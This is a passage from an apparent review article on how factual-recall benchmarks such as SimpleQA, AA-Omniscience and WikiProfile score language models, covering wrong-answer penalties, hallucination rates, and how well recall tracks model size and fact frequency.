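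Two other results from Lipton and colleagues also apply to SimpleQA. First, the decision about one item depends on performance on all the others. A model with a 25% chance of answering a question correctly should answer it if its F-score is 40% and leave it blank if its F-score is 60%, although the user runs the same risk in both cases. Second, a program with no idea which items are more likely to deserve a label should apply it to all of them. Likewise, a model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones gets its best F-score by never abstaining.

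A fixed penalty for wrong answers avoids both oddities. If a right answer earns 1 point, a blank 0 and a wrong answer −p, a guess with probability q of being right earns q − p(1 − q) on average. That is positive when q is greater than p / (1 + p). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9, no matter how well the model does on other questions. The whole score is above zero only if the model's attempted accuracy exceeds the same threshold. No model in the original SimpleQA tests reached the 90% needed with a penalty of 9. Wei and colleagues mention that this kind of score has no loophole, but that the choice of p is somewhat arbitrary.

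### Similar scores from different behaviour

On SimpleQA in 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had similar F-scores, 8.6% and 8.2%. GPT-4o-mini answered 90.5% of the questions wrongly and abstained on 0.9%, while Claude 3 Haiku answered 19.6% wrongly and abstained on 75.3%. Their net scores, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, were −82 and −15.

A year later, SimpleQA Verified produced an even closer match, with F-scores of 28.3% for Claude Opus 4 and 28.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Based on the shares that Haas and colleagues report, Claude answered about 16% of the questions incorrectly and Gemini about 69%. Claude left 64.5% of the questions blank. If it had guessed on those questions and got 15% of them right, its F-score would have risen slightly to 28.9%, while its share of wrong answers would have risen to about 71%, close to Gemini's.

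The net score separates such pairs, but models with very different accuracy and hallucination rates can still have nearly the same net score. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) compares Google's model of that name with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the first edition of AA-Omniscience. Argon had a net score of 42, with 50% of its answers correct and a hallucination rate of 15%. Astra had a net score of 43, with 63% correct and a hallucination rate of 51%.

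These figures can be used to calculate the share of all questions that each model answered wrongly. For Argon, it is 15% of the 50% of questions it didn't answer correctly, or 7.5%. For Astra, it is 51% of the remaining 37%, or 18.9%, which would give a net score of 44. The published score is 43, so the unrounded values must be closer to 62.6% correct and 19.2% wrong. The comparison below uses values that fit all the published figures.

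| Score | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 63% | Astra |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 7.5% | 19% | Argon |
| Attempted accuracy | 87% | 77% | Argon |
| F-score | 63% | 69% | Astra |
| Net score (penalty 1) | 42 | 43 | Astra |
| Penalty 3 | 27 | 5 | Argon |
| Penalty 9 | −18 | −110 | Argon |

Astra's one-point lead in net score means little, because it could result from the choice of the 6,000 questions alone. Which model ranks higher depends almost entirely on the penalty for a wrong answer. The two models tie at a penalty of about 1.1, very close to the value Jackson and colleagues chose. They suggest that a future version might subtract only half a point, which would put Astra ahead by about 7 points. With a penalty of 3, Argon leads by more than 20.

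The choice between the two depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. If a person checks every answer anyway, Astra is the better choice because it gets 13 more answers right per 100 questions. If a wrong drug dose or court ruling would go unnoticed, Argon is safer. With a penalty of 9, both would score below 0, which is what a model that never answered would score.

These recalculations assume that both models would give the same answers whatever the penalty, which may not be true. The AA-Omniscience prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, but not by how much. A model that can adjust its caution might leave more questions unanswered if the prompt specified a 9-point penalty for each mistake.

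### The hallucination rate on its own

The hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. It is meant to show what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. A model can get a very low rate by hardly ever answering. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with roughly one billion parameters, had the lowest rate on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, at 1%. Such a small model can hold few expert-level facts, so it must have abstained on the great majority of questions. That may be good behaviour, but it doesn't make the model a useful source of professional knowledge.

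The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. A model that gets 50 out of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and leaves 40 blank has a rate of 10 out of 50, or 20%. If it learns the answers to 30 of the blank questions and still gets 10 wrong, its rate rises to 10 out of 20, or 50%, even though it is far more likely to help a user and no more likely to mislead one.

The top model on a test can therefore have a high hallucination rate. On the current edition of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The gap between the two figures means that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Since it failed to give a correct answer to only 21%, its hallucination rate is about 57% (between 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding). Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rates, at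 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, another very small model, is third at 8%.

Argon's rate was 15% on the first edition and 4% on the second. Artificial Analysis changed the test between the two by dropping easy questions, correcting faulty ones and adding others. It warns that scores from the two editions are not directly comparable, so the drop does not show that the model improved. The corrections could matter a lot for a model that answers only when it is nearly certain, because faulty reference answers may account for a large part of the few answers marked wrong.

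A model can lose points for giving more right answers even when a score combines its hallucination rate with its accuracy. Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the complement of the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. With 79% right, 12% wrong and 9% blank, Claude Fable 5.2 earns 7.90 points for accuracy and 2.14 for its hallucination rate, a total of 10.04. If it correctly answered one more question in every 100 instead of leaving it blank, the accuracy part would rise to 8.00, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, reducing the second part to 2.00 and the total to 10.00. It would still gain points by replacing a wrong answer with a right one.

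The three raw shares (right, wrong and blank) avoid these difficulties, and readers can calculate any of the scores from them. A published table that gives only a net score or only a hallucination rate leaves out information that users need.

### Whether right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing

Most benchmarks for language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a wrong answer scores the same as no answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is a major reason models still hallucinate. Their argument about grading does not depend on the paper's separate statistical argument about how errors arise in pretraining.

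If two models have the same knowledge, but one abstains when unsure and the other always gives its best guess, the second will score higher on any right-or-wrong test because some of its guesses will be right. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. An answer with any chance of being right has an expected score above zero, while a blank scores zero. If developers keep the versions of a model that do best on leaderboards, they will tend to keep the ones that guess. Search tools don't remove this incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score when a search fails to find the answer.

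"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science and programming, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate answers on a scale, and it may rate "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains a hallucination. Language models used as graders can add to the incentive to guess in other tests too, because they sometimes accept a wrong answer that sounds convincing.

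Kalai and colleagues conclude that another hallucination benchmark would not help much, because a model that does well on it by abstaining will do worse on the many others. They want to change the mainstream tests instead, so that each question states a confidence target t and tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t / (1 − t) points. With this penalty, answering gains points on average only when the model's chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50% and 9 for a target of 90%. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but its formula gives 3. Some school and university entrance exams have used similar scoring, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

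Wrong-answer penalties are not new in hallucination research either, but this proposal is unusual because the model is told the penalty before it answers. This addresses the most obvious objection to penalties, that any value is arbitrary. If the penalty is hidden, a model that answers more readily scores better at low values and one that abstains more often scores better at high values, as Argon and Astra show, and developers will disagree about which value is right. If the penalty is stated, one model could score best at every value by abstaining more often as the penalty rises, so even a randomly chosen value would be fair. Testers could check for this ability, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration, by comparing a model's right and wrong answers at different penalties.

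The argument depends on test scores influencing how developers train models. OpenAI's own summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues states that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations but encourage guessing. More direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that makes rewarded responses more likely, because there the grade is itself the training signal. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that rewarding models only for right answers often makes their stated confidence less accurate and raises their rate of wrong answers in other subject areas.

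*Beyond Binary Rewards* proposes having the model state its confidence in each answer and rewarding it with 1 point for a right answer, minus a Brier score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model guesses someone's birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, it loses almost a full point on average by claiming to be certain, but practically nothing by stating its true chance. The model can therefore still guess, but has no reason to overstate its confidence. Training with this reward improved both accuracy and confidence estimates.

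Right-or-wrong grading cannot fully explain why models guess instead of abstaining. OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same public leaderboards in 2024, yet GPT-4o-mini abstained on 0.9% of SimpleQA questions and Claude 3 Haiku on 75.3%. Google released Argon although its accuracy on AA-Omniscience was 5 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. These cases are consistent with a weaker version of the argument, that right-or-wrong grading discourages developers from making models cautious but does not prevent it.

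It is also uncertain how much a stated penalty would change the behaviour of existing models. DeepSeek-V3 invented three birthdays for Kalai despite being told to answer only if it knew. The AA-Omniscience prompt asks models to admit ignorance, but when the benchmark appeared, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had a hallucination rate of 81%, and only three of the 36 models tested had a net score above zero. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that today's models may not adjust to a stated target. They would reply that developers have had little reason to train models to do so, and that putting the targets into the main benchmarks would give them one. Settling the question would take new tests that vary the penalty, ideally before and after training with penalties, rather than a rescoring of old answers.

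Penalties can also reward models for refusing too many questions. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that refused every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of the 36. Even the most reticent real model attempted 42% of the questions. The high rank reflects how poorly most models did at a penalty of 1 and doesn't show that refusing is useful. Reporting accuracy next to the net score helps readers distinguish a model that scores well by refusing from one that answers correctly.

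A harder problem for the proposal is that three grades are too few to describe what people want from an answer. A birthday wrong by a day and a drug dose wrong by a factor of ten each count as one mistake. "Probably in autumn" may be more helpful than a blank or a confident date, but SimpleQA's grading gives it no credit. Kalai and colleagues accept this and call the choice between correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", but defend it as an improvement on tests with only two outcomes. Their defence seems right for short factual questions, where most answers are a single name, date or number. It is less convincing for long answers, which can contain one false statement among fifty true ones.

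## What a right answer shows about stored knowledge

A model that correctly names KVOS-TV may have stored the fact during training, guessed, worked the answer out from other facts or looked it up. If accuracy mainly reflects stored facts, models should do better on facts that appear often in their training text, and larger models should do better than smaller ones. Researchers found both patterns before SimpleQA existed.

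### Frequency and size

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that supported the answers to questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They used software to identify the people, places and things mentioned in the training text of several open models, then counted the documents that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer. For the question of which city the poet Dante was born in, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when roughly ten documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

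These counts are rough. Kandpal and colleagues read one document for each of 300 questions, and only a third of them contained enough information to answer the question. Two checks make it unlikely that questions about rare facts are harder for some other reason. People given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest documents. The team also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents supporting a sample of the questions. Accuracy on those questions fell substantially where the original training text had contained many such documents, which suggests that the documents cause the right answers.

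In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern without access to the training text. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on 16 kinds of fact, such as a film's director or a person's place of birth. They used monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate how much the web discusses each subject. Accuracy rose with page views for almost every kind of fact, and the link was stronger in larger models. The best version of GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly, and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo answered 25% correctly.

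The two teams disagreed about whether size helps with rare facts. On the 4,000 PopQA questions about the least popular subjects, a 6-billion-parameter model scored 15%, a 20-billion-parameter model 16% and GPT-3 19%. Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models mostly gain knowledge of popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily with size on questions with fewer than 100 supporting documents, but so slowly that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people.

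Later work on a much wider range of models helps reconcile these results. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 1,300 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Average accuracy rose by about 16 points with each tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variation in scores. At any one level, accuracy stays low until models are large enough, then climbs and finally flattens out. A tenfold increase in size added 30 points at the fourth level but only 2 at the seventh, where few models had begun to climb. The models that Mallen and colleagues tested may have been too small to gain much on the rarest subjects.

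*Predictable Confabulations* describes the same effect for academic references. In its test, 16 open models each listed ten references on each of 24 topics. Model size explained 42% of the variation in quality, and the number of papers on the topic explained another 18%. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Larger models can therefore recall less famous papers as well.

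Even very large models still know much less about rare topics than common ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 for references on climate change and 0.43 for references on preventing school dropout in rural areas. *Predictable Confabulations* estimates that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the second topic. Kandpal and colleagues calculated 10¹⁸ parameters for their rare questions, which is 20,000 times as many. The tasks and targets differ, but a gap that large is a good reason to distrust both extrapolations.

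Accuracy depends on how often the training text states the particular fact, which can differ greatly from how often it mentions the subject. A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, but few of them mention the year it opened. For subjects with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, the models in Bojie Li's study gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding or opening year only 47% of the time. For obscure subjects, the gap was 4 points. Kandpal and colleagues likewise found that, for facts with fewer than five supporting documents, the number of documents about the subject alone did not predict accuracy.

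A more direct test is to remove facts from the training text. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary models with models trained on anonymised text. Without any documents to consult, an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model answered 40.3% of the questions correctly on LAMA, a test of factual knowledge, and its counterpart trained on anonymised text answered 3.8%. General skill with language therefore contributes very little to such scores.

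The short-question benchmarks show the same link with size. When AA-Omniscience appeared, Jackson and colleagues reported that larger open-weight models tended to have higher accuracy, with two of the largest, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1, at the top. The net score followed size less closely. Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than versions of Kimi K2, a larger model, because it had a low hallucination rate. Accuracy is therefore the better measure of how much a model knows.

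Bojie Li found published SimpleQA scores for only ten open-weight models of known size. Size explained about 90% of the variation in their scores, compared with 52% for 30 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Among models of the same size, GPQA Diamond scores rose by about 2 points a month, while SimpleQA scores rose by 0.03. Ten models are too few to be conclusive, but Li's own questions gave a similar result for 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Newer models of a given size seem to reason better than older ones without knowing noticeably more facts.

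### How many facts a model can hold

If facts take up space in a model's weights, that space should be measurable. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people. They chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random from fixed lists, so they knew exactly how much information the biographies contained. A value chosen from D equally likely options carries log₂ D bits, so a birth date, with 67,200 options, carries about 16 bits, and a university, with 300, carries about 8.

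Allen-Zhu and Li used each model's accuracy to calculate the smallest number of bits it must have stored, then divided this by its number of parameters. The result was close to 2 bits per parameter across many sizes and designs, provided the model saw each fact 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, it was about 1 bit. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Real web text also contains a lot of junk, so 2 bits per parameter is probably an overestimate for the rare facts in SimpleQA.

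In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters can memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter. They separated what a model retains about its particular training data from the general patterns it has learned. To measure total capacity, they trained models on uniformly random data, which has no general patterns to learn.

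The two figures differ because they measure different things. Morris and colleagues counted everything a model retained about random sequences. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts in their biographies, though their models also had to learn how English sentences express those facts. That extra learning would lower the second figure, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to tell how much of the gap it explains. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits is more relevant to factual questions.

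At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. The five values in one biography carry about 47 bits in total, or just over 9 bits each, so the model could hold about 1.5 billion such facts if we ignore the space needed for the names. A real model also has to store grammar, programming and much else. Even if it used only 1% of this capacity for simple facts, it would hold 15 million of them, or 15,000 for each of the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified.

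A sample this small can still be useful because its precision, like that of an opinion poll, depends mainly on the number of questions asked. If a model answers about half of 1,000 randomly chosen questions correctly, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. The margin is just over 1 point for the 6,000 questions in AA-Omniscience, but about 8 points for one of its 42 topics, which average about 143 questions each. These margins apply only to the kind of question that the benchmark's writers and filters produce.

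### Estimating the size of closed models

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose how many parameters their leading models have. Since size predicts recall well among open models, Bojie Li used recall to estimate the size of closed ones. In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, Li estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters.

Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) soon challenged the estimate in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. They found that Li subtracted a point for each wrong answer but raised any negative score for a level of obscurity to zero, although Li's paper stated that negative scores were kept. This mostly helped small models, which guess a lot on hard questions. With their scores raised, accuracy appeared to grow more slowly with size, so GPT-5.5's high accuracy implied an enormous model. Sturb and LawrenceC also removed 131 questions that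 were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers, many of them about researchers who share a name with someone else.

| Version of the estimate | GPT-5.5, in trillions of parameters | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bojie Li, first version | 9.7 | 3.2 to 29.0 |
| Sturb and LawrenceC | 1.5 | 0.3 to 8.3 |
| Bojie Li, revised version | 4.7 | 1.5 to 15.1 |

Li accepted the criticism and replied that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes 89 faulty questions and presents its estimates as wide ranges. Sturb and LawrenceC did not consider their own estimate of 1.5 trillion parameters reliable either. They took the large change as evidence that the method is too sensitive to scoring choices.

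The revised method is still sensitive to small changes in accuracy. About 5 more points double the estimated size, and abstentions can easily shift accuracy by that much. The estimate was about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 without thinking (text that a model generates to work through a question before it answers) and 236 billion for Claude Opus 4.8. Li does not believe that the model shrank, and attributes the drop to the later version's more frequent refusals. The same problem affects accuracy on any short-question benchmark, since an abstention counts as a missing fact even when the model could have answered correctly.

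Training also affects the results. The method estimated Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, at about 18 billion, and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models at roughly four times their real size. Its estimates were within a factor of two for 72% of the open models. For Grok 4, a closed model, Li's estimate is 2.0 trillion parameters, with a range of 0.6 to 6.3 trillion. Elon Musk has stated that it has 3 trillion, according to Jackson and colleagues. His figure falls within Li's range, but the range is wide enough to include almost any plausible size.

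*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses memorised passages from popular texts instead of factual questions. The method can test which of two models is larger and estimate a minimum number of parameters for each. A minimum is more cautious than an estimate of actual size, because a model may have room for far more text than it has memorised.

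Many current models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so their "size" can mean either the total number of parameters or the number in use at one time. In Li's data, the total explained 67% of the variation in accuracy among such models, and the number in use explained 41%. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that the models differ little in the number in use, which makes it look like a worse predictor than it is. The typical prediction errors of the two measures were fairly close. The experiments with invented biographies give clearer evidence that the total matters, so a model that is cheap and fast to run can still store a lot of knowledge. In those experiments, a model with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters at a time, yet its capacity was just 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary model with the same total.

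### Guesses and inferences

Some questions contain strong clues to their answers. Mallen and colleagues noticed that models could often infer a person's nationality from the name, and that they tended to give the most common answer when there were few options, such as "red" for a colour. In another question set, a question about the capital of the canton of Marseille-Belsunce contained the answer, Marseille. When questions asked which country something is in, accuracy was high even for obscure subjects and did not rise with popularity. This pattern is what we would expect if models were using such clues. Guessing may also explain part of the 15% that a fairly small model scored on PopQA's least popular subjects.

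A right answer is more likely to come from memory when it is hard to guess and when the model knows many facts of that kind. The table shows what share of a model's right answers would come from memory if it always answered correctly when it had stored the fact and guessed otherwise. The chances of guessing a date of birth or a university correctly come from the lists that Allen-Zhu and Li used, and the chance for nationality is only an illustration.

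| Question | Chance of a lucky guess | Right answers from memory if the model knows 50% of such facts | Same, if it knows 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full date of birth | 1 in 67,200 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| University | 1 in 300 | 99.7% | 97% |
| Year, narrowed to a 20-year span | 1 in 20 | 95% | 69% |
| Multiple choice with four options | 1 in 4 | 80% | 31% |
| Nationality, with a revealing surname | 1 in 2 | 67% | 18% |

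A correct full date is thus strong evidence of a stored fact, while a correct nationality can be very weak evidence. Universities are easier to guess in practice than in the table, because a model that knows someone's country and profession can narrow the choice to a few famous institutions. Multiple-choice tests are a particularly poor way to measure knowledge of obscure facts. A model that knows 10% of the answers and guesses the rest at random would score 32.5% with four options, but only about 10.3% if it had to name one of 300 universities unaided.

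Lucky guesses probably add little to SimpleQA scores. GPT-4o-mini attempted 99% of the questions and got only 8.6% right, so even if all its answers were guesses, they succeeded less than 9% of the time. A larger model can guess better because it knows more about the surrounding subject, but lucky guesses are unlikely to account for most of GPT-4o's 38.2%. Guessing matters more when comparing low scores, because a difference of 2 or 3 points between two small models could come from one of them guessing more often.

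Li designed some questions to make guessing harder. A model with no stored knowledge of a computer scientist may still guess the person's research field, so 345 of the original 1,400 questions asked for the field and for one paper, system, institution or co-author. The right field without one of these details earned only half a point. Li also excluded questions that a model could answer by applying a rule, such as those about the systematic names of chemical elements. Even so, half of all the models tested scored about 8% or more on the hardest questions, which none of the six models used to sort the questions by difficulty could answer. Li attributes part of this to luck and part to questions that were easier than their level suggested.

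It is harder to rule out that a model inferred the answer from related facts. One TriviaQA question asks which New York building designed by William Van Alen was the tallest brick building in the world in 1930. A model that links Van Alen to the Chrysler Building can answer correctly even if it has not stored the fact that the building is brick. An AA-Omniscience question mentioned in the paper by Jackson and colleagues asks how many arteries enter the lesser pelvis in adult males. A model that can name the arteries could count them, even if no training document stated the total.

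Whether such answers should count depends on the purpose of the test. They inflate an estimate of how many separate facts the weights contain. But deriving one fact from others is part of medical and legal expertise, so removing questions that can be answered this way would make the test less useful to someone choosing a model for that work. A benchmark score is therefore better read as the number of questions a model can answer from its weights than as a count of stored sentences. The score can also miss facts the model has stored, especially rare ones, which Calderon and colleagues found harder to recall.

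### Answers found by search

When a model can search, a right answer no longer shows that the fact was stored in its weights. The near-perfect results that Haas and colleagues report on SimpleQA Verified with tools show that a system can find and read the relevant pages, but they don't measure what the model would have known without them. Even simple retrieval can make up for a large difference in model size. When Mallen and colleagues gave the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo a single retrieved Wikipedia passage per question, it beat the much larger GPT-3 without retrieval on PopQA.

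Search can also produce a right answer by accident. One PopQA question is which country Pierre is in, meaning the city in South Dakota. Without retrieval, GPT-3 answered France. With retrieval, it received a passage about a basketball player named Pierre and answered that he was from the United States, which the test marked correct.

Testers can switch off the search tools they control, but when they test a closed model through its company's servers, they cannot see everything that happens there. Undeclared search should still show in the scores, because it weakens the two patterns that point to memory. When Kandpal and colleagues supplied the right Wikipedia paragraph with each question, models no longer did worse on rare facts and were even slightly more accurate on them than on common ones. If a small model did equally well on famous and obscure subjects, testers would therefore have reason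 to suspect search, though the model might also have been trained on the test questions.

Li looked for such traces and found none. No model exceeded about 28% on the hardest questions, many of which a search engine could have answered. This makes routine hidden search unlikely for the models in that study, but it cannot rule out occasional searches and does not cover models released since. Published scores can also mislead because some companies report results with search and others without, so Li had to exclude scores obtained with search before comparing benchmarks with model size. Two SimpleQA scores are comparable as measures of parametric knowledge only if both models answered without search.

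## What a wrong answer shows: missing facts and facts not recalled

SimpleQA gives a wrong answer the same grade whether the fact is missing from the model's weights or stored there but not recalled. Fixing a missing fact requires more training text or a larger model, while fixing a failure of recall requires changes to the model's later training or to the way it works through a question.

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiProfile to distinguish missing facts from facts not recalled. It has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, with ten questions about each. They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, with and without thinking, and collected eight answers to each question in each mode, or about 4.5 million in all.

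### One fact, ten questions

One example from Calderon and colleagues is that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. To test whether a model has stored this fact, they give it the Wikipedia text up to the club's name and ask it to continue, which closely resembles its task during pretraining. Because a chat model may continue with some other reasonable phrase, a second version replaces the unfinished sentence with a question. The fact counts as encoded if the model names the right club in more than half of its answers to either version. They turn thinking off to give the model less chance to work out the name from other facts.

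The knowledge test leaves out the passage. Two direct questions ask where Oasis first played, one close to Wikipedia's wording and one in everyday language. Two reversed questions ask which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The other four questions are multiple-choice versions of these. A model counts as knowing the fact only if more than half of its answers to each of the first four questions are right. Refusals and partly correct answers are left out of the count, so a model that answers a question correctly once and declines seven times passes that question.

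Each fact then falls into one of five profiles. If the model can neither finish the Oasis passage nor answer the questions, the profile is encoding failure. If it can finish the passage but fails at least one question even with thinking, the profile is recall failure. If it can finish the passage and answer all four questions, the profile is direct recall when it answers without thinking, and recall with thinking when it needs to think first, perhaps by going over the band's early days in Manchester.

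A model may also fail to finish the passage but answer the questions after thinking. For example, it may reason that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a well-known venue for new bands there. This is inference without encoding, which Calderon and colleagues consider less reliable because it can involve guessing.

### Stored facts that models fail to produce

| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
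|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Recall failure | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Recall with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Direct recall | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Inference without encoding | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

By this test, GPT-5 had stored 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98%. Without thinking, GPT-5 had stored but could not recall 34% of all the facts, and Gemini 3 Pro 26%. With thinking, these shares fell to 12% and 11%. The figures with thinking are slightly too favourable, because they count a fact as recalled if the model recalled it in either mode, and thinking sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one.

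In Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% as size increased from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. In an August 2026 summary of the work, Calderon and colleagues conclude that scaling improves what a model stores more than what it can access, and that further gains may depend less on scaling.

The same figures also support a more favourable view of scaling, because larger Gemma models stored more facts and recalled a greater share of them. Only stored facts can count as recall failures, so these failures tend to rise as a model stores more. The published shares imply that, without thinking, the 1-billion-parameter model recalled 6% of the facts it had stored, the 4-billion one 24%, the 12-billion one 37% and the 27-billion one 47%.

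Recall was especially poor for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. The gap in storage was much larger in small models such as Gemma 3 4B. Kandpal, Mallen and their colleagues had already found that models do badly on rare facts. Small models seem to lack many of these facts, whereas the largest have stored most of those in Wikipedia's opening paragraphs but often can't produce them.

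Reversed questions were harder too. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had stored, and both reversed questions for 74%.

Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. It also narrowed GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2. By thinking, models trained to do so correctly answered questions on 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but not recalled directly, compared with fewer than 20% of the facts they had not stored.

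### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A model passes the storage test if it succeeds at either of two tasks, but it must pass all four questions to count as knowing the fact. This difference alone can produce a gap between the two pass rates, even if every task and question is equally hard. If a model has a 90% chance of passing each one, independently of the others, it will pass at least one of the two tasks 99% of the time but all four questions only 66% of the time. GPT-5's figures are similar, at 95% and 62%.

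Real results are not independent, and GPT-5's figures allow a fairer comparison. The answer to both storage tasks is the club, so the direct questions are the closest match. GPT-5 failed at least one direct question for 17% of the facts it had stored, and at least one of the four questions for 35%. So about half of the reported gap comes from also requiring correct answers to the reversed questions. SimpleQA tests each fact in only one direction, so GPT-5's failure rates of 17% on direct questions and 26% on reversed ones are better guides to its errors there than the combined rate of 35%.

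Requiring a model to succeed with both wordings may widen the gap a little more. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in success rates in 104 comparisons between the bookish and everyday wordings, but a model can have the same success rate with both while failing on different facts.

The passage is a more serious concern, because a model might infer the missing name from its text (median length 100 words) without having stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro select the facts and told it to avoid guessable ones, such as the country of an airline based in Johannesburg. Yet the same instructions call "tennis player" an excellent choice after the words "is a British professional", although it isn't hard to guess. Later checks removed trivial or badly matched questions, along with almost a third of the facts remaining at that stage, so the final set may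 contain few such cases. Testing models on passages about events after their training data ends would measure the problem directly.

By the published test, GPT-5 had not stored 4.7% of the facts, and it had stored another 16% but failed the direct questions on them. If it had inferred about 6% of all the facts from the passages, missing facts would be as common as stored facts that it failed to recall. Inference on that scale is possible, since Gemma 3 1B passed the storage test for 14% of the facts but knew only 1%, and some of its completions may have been guesses. GPT-5 therefore probably failed more often because it couldn't recall facts than because it lacked them.

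Other design choices affect the results less. When Calderon and colleagues raised the threshold for the storage test from half of the answers to 99%, the strongest models still passed for nearly all the facts. Their grader, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with one based on GPT-5 on 98.2% of 4,160 answers. Reversed questions were still harder when the comparison included facts the models had not stored, and when it covered only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

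Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts and that their results may not hold for other sources. They took their facts from opening paragraphs, which probably makes the results even less general, since other websites often repeat the main facts about a subject. The number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, the answer to a SimpleQA question, is likely to appear in far fewer documents. The finding that strong models have stored 95 to 98% of the facts therefore can't be assumed to hold for SimpleQA, and still less for the professional questions in AA-Omniscience.

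### The reversal curse

Researchers can control the order in which a model sees the parts of a fact by training it on invented facts. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 further training on statements about people who don't exist, such as a film director called Daphne Barrington, with 30 paraphrases of each statement. When given a description, the model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time if the description had come before the name in training, but never if the name had come first.

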